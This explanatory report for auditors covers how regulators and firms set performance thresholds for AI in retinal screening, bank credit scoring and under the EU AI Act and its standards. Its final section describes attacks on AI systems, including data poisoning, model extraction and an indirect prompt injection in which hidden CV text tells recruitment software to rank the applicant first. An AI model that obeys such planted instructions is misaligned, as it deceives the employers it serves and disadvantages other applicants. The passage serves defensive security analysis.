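The protocol in IDx-DR's original file defined which changes required the company to return to the FDA, while a predetermined change control plan defines which changes it may make without returning. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers AI devices on all the main routes to market.

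A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and release of each new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA's December 2024 guidance gives examples of suitable changes, such as retraining on new data from the same patient population, adding support for another camera model, or improving performance for a subgroup. The changes cannot alter the device's intended use.

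A maker of retinal software might plan to retrain its network once a year. Its protocol could require a test on 600 new patients, with lower confidence limits of at least 82 per cent for sensitivity and 87 per cent for specificity, and no loss of more than 2 percentage points against the original version. If a retrained network found more disease but its lower limit for specificity was 86 per cent, the maker would have to record the failure and could not release that network. The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original and the previous one. Comparing it only with the previous version could miss a 5-point loss that built up over five updates of 1 point each.

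As with the landing aid, testing several versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. If each version's true sensitivity is exactly at the limit, the chance of passing is about 2.5 per cent for a single version, but the chance that at least one of five passes on independent test sets is about 12 per cent. The plan should therefore specify how many attempts are allowed.

The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, whereas aviation authorities still exclude systems that learn in service. The FDA suggests that makers set limits on such updates. A change outside the plan, or one made without following the protocol, will probably require a new submission.

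### Guidance in the United States and rules in the EU

In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers the whole life of an AI device. It includes advice on usability testing and an example of a model card, a short public description of a system and its performance. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising this guidance and drafting advice on generative AI. Unlike the special controls, FDA guidance is not binding, even when final.

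In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses devices above the lowest risk class under the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, and makers do not agree their performance goals with a central regulator. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Retinopathy can cause irreversible blindness, so the class depends partly on how directly a missed case would lead to blindness.

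The Regulation sets no minimum sensitivity either. The maker specifies the level of clinical evidence and justifies it to the notified body. It may use data from an equivalent device if it shows clinical, technical and biological equivalence and has sufficient access to that device's data. As adopted in 2017, the Regulation has no counterpart to the FDA's change control plan. The AI Act adds separate duties. The Regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a European buyer may have to ask the maker for the kind of trial information that the FDA has published for IDx-DR.

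### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that a device can reach patients because it resembles an earlier one, with little clinical evidence of its own. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study, and 218 stated that there had been none. When a summary reports no study, hospitals have no performance figure to check, although the omission does not prove that the device performs badly.

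The FDA made its general case for the 510(k) route before these findings. When it moved some image-reading software to 510(k), it argued that the route reduces the burden on companies and gives patients earlier access, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. This argument is reasonable for a small change to a well-understood product but weaker for a neural network, because the veterans' study found that two networks with the same purpose and the same kind of input can make very different errors.

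Retinal screening is better protected than most fields because the special controls require clinical data from every new device. The goals in AEYE-1 were also stricter than the 75 and 77.5 per cent that IDx-DR had to exceed. As a further safeguard, when a device has a change control plan, the law requires competitors to compare their products with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker has since changed under the plan.

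The special controls would not by themselves stop a future maker from proposing lower goals. The FDA could add a minimum sensitivity to the controls, but it would also have to specify the reference standard, because almost identical versions of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97 per cent against one standard and 87 per cent against another.

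## Credit scoring in banks: limits the institution sets and must defend

A US bank that builds a credit-scoring model normally sets the model's performance goals itself, whereas IDx discussed its goals with the FDA. Supervisors examine how the bank manages the model.

Suppose a bank trains a model on 50,000 past personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment record to estimate the probability of default within a year. The bank lends if the estimate is below 6 per cent.

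### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on such models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve published it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance centered on "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, validate them and review each one at least once a year.

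The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps most of the process. The bank enters the loan model in its inventory with enough information for others to understand the risks. It then rates the model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A model that decides thousands of loans needs rigorous oversight, while one that forecasts branch queues may need little more than monitoring.

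Validation normally comes before first use. The validators examine the model's design, data and assumptions. If the theory behind it is hard to assess, they may compare it with other models. For the loan model, they could check whether it predicts defaults better than a simple scorecard that adds up points. Outcomes analysis then compares the predictions with what borrowers did, and monitoring checks whether new products, customers or market conditions have made the model less reliable.

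The numerical limits are part of the outcomes analysis. If results persistently fall outside the bank's own "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. SR 26-2 doesn't suggest a value for any threshold.

The new guidance is also looser than the old. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not require an annual review. It gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' position in the organisation. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Above all, supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring SR 26-2, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

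In August 2026, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe practices and on the formal criticisms that examiners send to banks. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for such criticism, out of concern that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

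SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners to cover these on 4 November, and calls AI "super intelligence" in it. The loan model stays under the April guidance, but an agent that collects an applicant's documents and approves the loan would fall under the November framework. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no requirements for banks, and monitoring thresholds may vary with the use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks and have their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

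### Ranking borrowers and predicting defaults

A bank might set these limits for the loan model:

| Property | Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| discrimination | Gini coefficient | at least 0.50 |
| calibration | actual against predicted defaults in each risk grade | no excess that is significant at 95 per cent confidence |
| population stability | population stability index | investigate from 0.1, act above 0.25 |

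Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is the model's ability to separate borrowers who repay from those who default. Testers pick one borrower of each kind at random and check whether the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. The share of pairs in the right order is the AUC, the "area under the curve". A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The Gini coefficient rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

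Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

If the loan model orders 78 per cent of pairs correctly, its Gini is 0.56, above the limit of 0.50. But if the test covered 10,000 loans, of which 200 defaulted, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Gini runs from about 0.48 to 0.64 by a common approximation, so the true value may be below the limit. Another 10,000 repaid loans would hardly narrow the interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of defaulters.

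A model can rank borrowers well and still predict the wrong number of defaults. Doubling every estimated probability would leave the Gini unchanged, but the bank would reject many people it should accept. Calibration tests therefore compare predicted and actual defaults. If a risk grade contains 2,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 3 per cent, the bank expects 60 defaults. If the prediction were right and defaults were independent, 78 or more would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. A model with 78 defaults in this grade would therefore fail a test at 95 per cent confidence but pass one at 99 per cent, and the bank chooses the confidence level.

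Defaults are not independent, because a rise in unemployment affects many borrowers at once. The 78 defaults may therefore reflect a bad year rather than a fault in the model. A bank can reasonably widen its limit to allow for this, but it can also use the same argument to excuse a model that has deteriorated.

The Gini and calibration tests also leave out the applicants the bank turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects most self-employed people, both results may still look good. To check for this, the bank can lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, or buy data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. An auditor should ask whether it has done either.

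### The population stability index

It takes a year to find out whether this year's borrowers default. Meanwhile, the bank can check whether its applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band then and now:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share in band i when the bank developed the model, and aᵢ is the share today. For the loan model, the calculation might look like this:

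| Score band | At development | Today | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| 5 (lowest risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The contributions add up to a PSI of 0.126, so the bank should investigate. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change that deserves investigation, and above 0.25 means a large change that requires action.

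These cut-offs are a rule of thumb from practice, usually traced to Edward Lewis's 1994 handbook, *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*, and repeated in later textbooks. Yurdakul and Naranjo, who worked out the statistical properties of the index in 2019, point out that lenders use the cut-offs without reference to how often the cut-offs raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

How often false alarms occur depends on the number of applicants and the number of bands. Suppose a small lender compares 100 applications a month with a very large development sample. Even if nothing has changed, Yurdakul and Naranjo's approximation puts the PSI above 0.1 in about 35 per cent of months with ten bands, but only 4 per cent with five. For a bank with 100,000 applications a month, chance alone would almost never produce a PSI above 0.001, so a value of 0.09 reflects a real change, even though it counts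 as negligible under the customary rule.

The choice of bands also affects the result when the change is real. If the bank in the example merged its three riskiest bands into one and its two safest into another, the PSI would fall from 0.126 to 0.079, and the bank would not investigate. The index also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the shares in the "today" column were reversed, with 30 per cent of applicants in the riskiest band, the PSI would still be 0.126, although the bank would face much higher losses.

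A significance test would correct for sample size, but *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the objection that such a test is too strict for large lenders, because it detects minuscule changes. It is more useful to ask whether a change is large enough to harm the scorecard's predictions. The review allows less change for more important scorecards, where an inaccurate score could cost more. Unlike the customary cut-offs, this gives the bank a reason for its limit, but the bank still has to choose the figure.

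### The four-fifths rule

None of these measures shows whether the model treats groups of applicants differently. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 men and 180 of 400 women. The approval rates are 60 and 45 per cent, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The four-fifths rule comes from US employment law. In the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies said they would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Even in hiring, this was a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine. A smaller difference could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on very few people.

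The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, prohibits discrimination but contains no such ratio. A bank with a ratio of 0.9 can therefore still violate the Act, for example by using an applicant's sex directly, and a ratio of 0.75 does not prove a violation. In July 2025, the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a group. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act, so an auditor should check the regulation's current text.

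The ratio of approval rates can hide large differences in rejection rates when most applicants are approved, as can happen in lending. If a bank approves 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.84 and the bank passes, although it rejects the second group four times as often. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race or sex, so they often have to estimate group membership from names and addresses. Errors in those estimates distort the ratio.

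EU law has no equivalent figure either. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, says indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic. DIN's *Fairness of AI-based applications in the financial sector* (2025), a German specification, covers how to choose and justify a fairness measure. A bank could require equal approval rates across groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay. If default rates differ between the groups, the same model can pass one measure and fail the other.

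### BSI's catalogue for finance

In June 2025, BSI published its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, meant to help banks and insurers across the EU implement the AI Act, under which credit scoring counts as high-risk from December 2027. The catalogue suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks. According to a description of the same title by the consultancy d-fine, it contains almost 100 criteria, each with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods and references to the underlying rules.

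iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), a summary by another consultancy, lists the ten areas: AI security and robustness, IT security, monitoring, performance, governance, human oversight, fairness, transparency, data quality, and development. A questionnaire at the start adapts the audit to the system and its risks.

The performance area includes resistance to overfitting, which occurs when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. The corresponding legal duty is the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy". An auditor could test the loan model for overfitting by comparing its Gini on the training loans with its Gini on later loans. If the values were 0.70 and 0.56, someone would have to decide whether a gap of 0.14 is acceptable.

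Nicole Trebel, a consultant at the security company usd, says in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) that BSI's criteria catalogues define no specific thresholds, methods or testing processes and require companies to take a great deal of responsibility themselves. BSI does suggest methods, but the bank or its auditor still has to choose one and set the pass mark. Trebel adds that BSI describes meeting the criteria only as a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act.

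A bank that sets its limits late could run short of time to retrain a model that fails them. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, urges banks to test their scoring models for bias now because retraining a model takes months.

### DORA and the European Banking Authority

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers a bank's information technology, including AI, and requires the bank to manage technical risks, report major incidents, test its systems and control its dependence on suppliers. At least once a year, the bank must test systems that support critical or important functions.

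BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) is non-binding guidance on applying DORA to AI, from development and testing to operation and decommissioning. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) summarises the guidance as advising banks to bring AI into their existing frameworks for governance, testing and suppliers.

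The figures in DORA's detailed rules concern disruption. For instance, an incident that affects more than 100,000 clients meets one of the thresholds for classing it as major. The loan model could withstand a cyber attack, recover from a power cut within minutes and still rank borrowers badly, so a DORA test report cannot replace outcomes analysis.

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Banks can therefore reuse much of their existing documentation on governance and risk management. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on granting loans, banks should already understand, document and monitor automated credit models, but the guidelines set no minimum Gini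 or maximum PSI.

### The case for and against self-set limits

The supervisors mainly argue that the right limit depends on the context. SR 26-2 notes that similar models may present different risks at two banks. A model's Gini also depends on who applies. It will be higher at a bank whose applicants range from surgeons with savings to people already in arrears than at one that lends only to civil servants, because very different borrowers are easier to rank. Under a legal minimum of 0.50, a good model might therefore fail at the second bank and a mediocre one pass at the first. Proportionality is another reason not to fix a limit in law, since a small lender with ten defaults a year could not show that its model met any precise limit, however well it worked.

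Critics can object that a bank may choose a limit its model already meets. If validators measure a Gini of 0.52 and the bank then sets a minimum of 0.50, the model could not have failed the test. Outsiders also can't compare two banks that both report "within limits", since one may allow a PSI of 0.1 and the other 0.25, and they may calculate it using different bands. An auditor can partly address these problems by checking whether the bank set the limit before the test, who approved it and what happened after the last breach.

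A bank loses money when its model underestimates defaults, so shareholders have a reason to want strict limits on calibration. But wrongly rejecting reliable borrowers from a small group costs the bank little, and the applicants bear most of the harm. The case for leaving limits to the bank is therefore much weaker for fairness than for predicting defaults. Supervisors could address this by requiring every bank to report approval and default rates by group, calculated in the same way, without setting a single pass mark for all banks.

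## The EU AI Act: general duties and unfinished standards

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies the same set of duties to a bank's credit model and a clinic's retinal software. It requires providers to test such systems against thresholds they set in advance, but does not specify any itself. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the technical detail by April 2025. By October 2026, only one of their standards had legal effect, and it covers a company's procedures rather than its product's performance.

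Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan model for its own use is therefore a provider.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The testing duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include any AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Retinal screening software qualifies because it is a medical device that a notified body must assess.

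An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience has no safety function. The camera that stops the baler's belt when it detects a person is clearly a safety component. A network that decides how tightly to press the cardboard would be one only if a wrong setting could hurt somebody.

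A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Credit scoring falls under essential services. The biometrics entry covers searching for an unknown person's face but not one-to-one verification. A provider may exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

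Providers assess most listed systems themselves. For biometric systems, they can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards in full, so the standards partly determine who carries out the audit.

### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 ask of a test

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore cannot measure its system first and then choose a limit it already meets, although a bank can.

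Article 10 requires training, validation and test data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and the provider must examine them for bias.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, so a buyer has a figure to check. Robustness means withstanding errors and faults, for instance through redundancy. The cybersecurity duty covers attacks such as poisoning the training data and manipulating inputs.

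Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, one of the uses listed in the Act. The company decides beforehand that the software may reject at most 5 per cent of suitable candidates. In a test with 400 candidates whom recruiters consider suitable, the software rejects 18, or 4.5 per cent. The Act does not define a "probabilistic threshold". The software passes if the threshold applies to the observed rate, but fails if the company must show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent, because the upper bound is about 6.6 per cent.

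The data duty leaves a similar gap. If 40 of the 400 candidates are over 55 and the software rejects two of them, the observed rejection rate is 5 per cent, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 15 per cent. A sample of 40 may match the group's share of real applicants exactly and still be too small to show that the software treats the group acceptably.

The company could also have set the limit at 20 per cent and still have defined its threshold in advance. An authority that objected would have to argue that 20 per cent is not appropriate for recruitment, and the Act contains no figure to support that argument.

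### How a harmonised standard comes about

EU product laws have left technical details to standards since 1985. The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to a recognised standards body. For the AI Act, the bodies are CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. The request contains a closed list of standards to write. According to CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of training slides, the two bodies may refuse a request but cannot accept it with conditions.

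A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the AI standards. Commission officials attend its meetings without a vote. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote on the final text. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of compliance applies only after this citation, and a provider may still show compliance in another way.

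An auditor should start with Annex ZA or ZZ at the back of a harmonised standard, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. A standard does not have to cover every relevant duty, and the presumption of conformity extends only to the duties it covers.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that its checklist for assessing the draft standards requires that requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests be reproducible. A standard that covers every sector cannot set error limits, but it could prescribe how a provider derives a threshold, what sample and confidence level the test needs, and what the provider must record. Two auditors could then at least check the derivation in the same way. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, its main criticisms included the level of detail in the technical requirements.

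These are the main standards, with "prEN" marking a draft:

| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | cited in October |
| bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | public comment opened in October |
| quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 | in development |
| risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | in development |
| logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12–14 | in development |
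| accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | in development |
| cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | in development |
| conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | in development |

The standards that a tester needs most, on accuracy, robustness and data, are all among the unfinished ones.

### EN 18286 and what it offers a tester

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard specifies a quality management system for AI providers in any sector. It supports Article 17, which requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and the allocation of responsibility. The Commission had rejected the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, partly because it uses "risk"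 in a different sense from the Act.

A tester can use such a system to find out who set a threshold and when, which version of the software was tested, and whether a failed test blocks a release. If the recruitment company raised its limit from 5 to 7 per cent a week after the test, the tester should be able to find the change in the records. The tester could not learn from them whether 5 per cent was a sensible limit or whether the 400 candidates resembled real applicants.

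CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI. These benefits are indirect for product testing, because the standard makes bad results harder to hide but testers still have no common definition of a bad result.

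### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that the two bodies missed both deadlines.

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Its recitals cite the missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons. Auditors should check that their copy of the Act includes these changes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks them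 in the full text.

Older systems can remain exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may continue to sell others without a conformity assessment, provided the design stays the same. A recruitment program first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 without having been assessed under the Act. A significant design change ends the exemption, but the relevant recital does not mention retraining. Providers and authorities may disagree about whether a network with the same structure but new weights has a new design.

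### Products that already have their own law

Annex I has two sections. Under Section A, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act applies directly alongside the law specific to each product. A provider can combine the paperwork, for instance by adding the risks the Act covers to an existing ISO 14971 risk management file. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit individual duties where the product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so the maker of a retinal screening system doesn't yet know exactly which duties it will face.

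Section B includes cars, trains and aircraft. Only a few articles of the Act apply to these products directly, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector. A carmaker does not have to show that its traffic-sign reader meets Article 15, but future type-approval rules may contain a similar requirement. In aviation, the amendment extended this obligation to further parts of the basic aviation law, and EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI are an early result.

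| System | How the Act applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| credit scoring, recruitment | directly, as listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| retinal screening | directly, with medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| person detector on a machine | through machinery law | by 2 August 2028 |
| sign recognition, train obstacle detector, landing aid | through transport law | depends on new sector rules |

The indirect approach avoids applying two sets of rules to the same brake or autopilot, and it leaves the decision to authorities that know the technology. Its weakness is that these authorities only have to "take into account" the requirements. They don't have to copy any of them or act by a set date.

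### The baler's camera under the Machinery Regulation

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Union said it made the change because the two laws overlapped. The baler's manufacturer will therefore deal mainly with the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

That regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this describes a network whose weights no longer change after sale. Even if it does not, the camera is on a second list because it is a protective device that detects people. Manufacturers of devices on that list may assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A standard written for light curtains is unlikely to cover a trained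 network, so the baler's manufacturer would probably need a notified body either way.

The regulation requires a risk assessment and a control system that withstands faults and foreseeable malicious interference. It sets no maximum miss rate for a person detector and lacks the AI Act's detailed duties on training data and declared accuracy. The amendment requires the Commission to close this gap with delegated acts, which are rules that add to or change parts of an existing law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those cited under the AI Act.

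Machinery thus has a firmer timetable than cars or aircraft. For a baler sold in March 2027, the auditor can ask how the manufacturer derived the 1 per cent limit on missed entries, but only as part of the general risk assessment. Under the new rules, the manufacturer should also have to show that it fixed the limit before testing and that its pictures represent the workers in the feed hall. The manufacturer will probably still set the limit itself, because the requirements the Commission has to reflect contain no figure.

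### Private committees and fundamental rights

Standards for light curtains involve mainly technical questions, but the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, will also influence what counts as fair, as Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. Napolitano cites rulings by Dutch and French equality bodies that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by gender. As with loans, the verdict can depend on whether the standard requires comparing all men and women or only equally qualified ones.

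In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the standards, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and noted that the standards involve broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

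The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission replied that this applies only after a standard has been cited, and that releasing drafts or minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, answered in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

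CEN and CENELEC defend their process by pointing to the public enquiry, the vote of national members and the extra information they provide about AI standards, including a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. But the newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), tells readers that current projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body. CEN and CENELEC have also signed an agreement under which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency will advise on the AI standards (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA*, 2026).

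The Commission adds that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21, according to a 2025 questionnaire. This is weak evidence of balance because the results are on a platform closed to the public, the Commission holds no official statistics, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. Membership numbers are also a poor measure of capacity. For example, the trade union confederation ETUC, which leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for standards work in all fields.

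The Commission has a better argument against applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. But publishing an expert's employer would not exclude anyone.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the drafting and reviews each standard before citing it. Anjinho still asked the Commission to use its available means to press the standards bodies to be more transparent.

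Secrecy also makes auditors' work harder. If the final bias standard permits several fairness measures, an auditor may need to know why the committee allowed each one and for which kinds of system. The minutes could contain this information, but the public cannot read them. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but the law may change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, which gives the Parliament and the member states an opportunity to require disclosure.

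## Security standards for AI: defining the attacker instead of a failure rate

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning, but it does not specify how skilled or well equipped the attacker may be. The standard meant to supply this detail, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, is already available and requires companies to analyse attacks and test for them, but it sets no limit on how many may succeed.

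### What a security requirement has to state

A miss rate is of little use against an attacker who can repeat whatever works, such as the baler's saboteur. Records of past attacks are more useful where attacks are common. A bank that sees thousands of attempted card frauds a day can count how many its software stops. But the count reflects the methods criminals used last month, and if the software stops most of them, criminals have a reason to switch to others.

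A security requirement therefore describes the attacker's access, knowledge, effort and goal. For the baler, the attacker might be someone who can enter the feed hall in any clothing but cannot open the controller, who knows the type of network but not its parameters, and who has 1,000 attempts to see whether the belt stops. The requirement is that this person cannot find clothing that hides the wearer. Testers then receive the same access, information and number of attempts. If they find nothing, that is evidence that the system resists attackers of similar skill, although a more inventive team might succeed with the same number of attempts.

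The boundary value is often an amount of effort. Suppose that copying a bank's loan model takes a million queries and that the bank allows each account 1,000 a day. An attacker with one account needs almost three years, but one with 200 accounts needs five days. The query limit therefore means little unless the requirement also states how many accounts the attacker is assumed to control.

### Four kinds of attack

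NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives auditors a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by when they occur in the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge.

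| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| evasion | alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | a patterned jacket hides its wearer from the baler's camera |
| data poisoning | tampers with the data from which a model learns | doctored pictures teach a retinal network to clear diseased eyes |
| model extraction | queries a model to reconstruct its parameters or copy its behaviour | a competitor copies a bank's loan model |
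| prompt injection | gives a language model instructions that override its intended use | hidden text in a CV tells recruitment software to rank the applicant first |

The CV is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instructions in a document that the system later reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types them into the system.

Attackers can also combine these methods. Someone who has extracted a copy of a model has white-box access to that copy, and inputs that cause errors in the copy often cause errors in the original too. A requirement written for a black-box attacker may therefore be too lenient if attackers can easily make many queries.

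NIST plans annual updates, but in May 2026 the OECD policy database entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) still listed the March 2025 edition. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that this edition also describes defences, with a warning that they are still developing.

### ETSI EN 304 223

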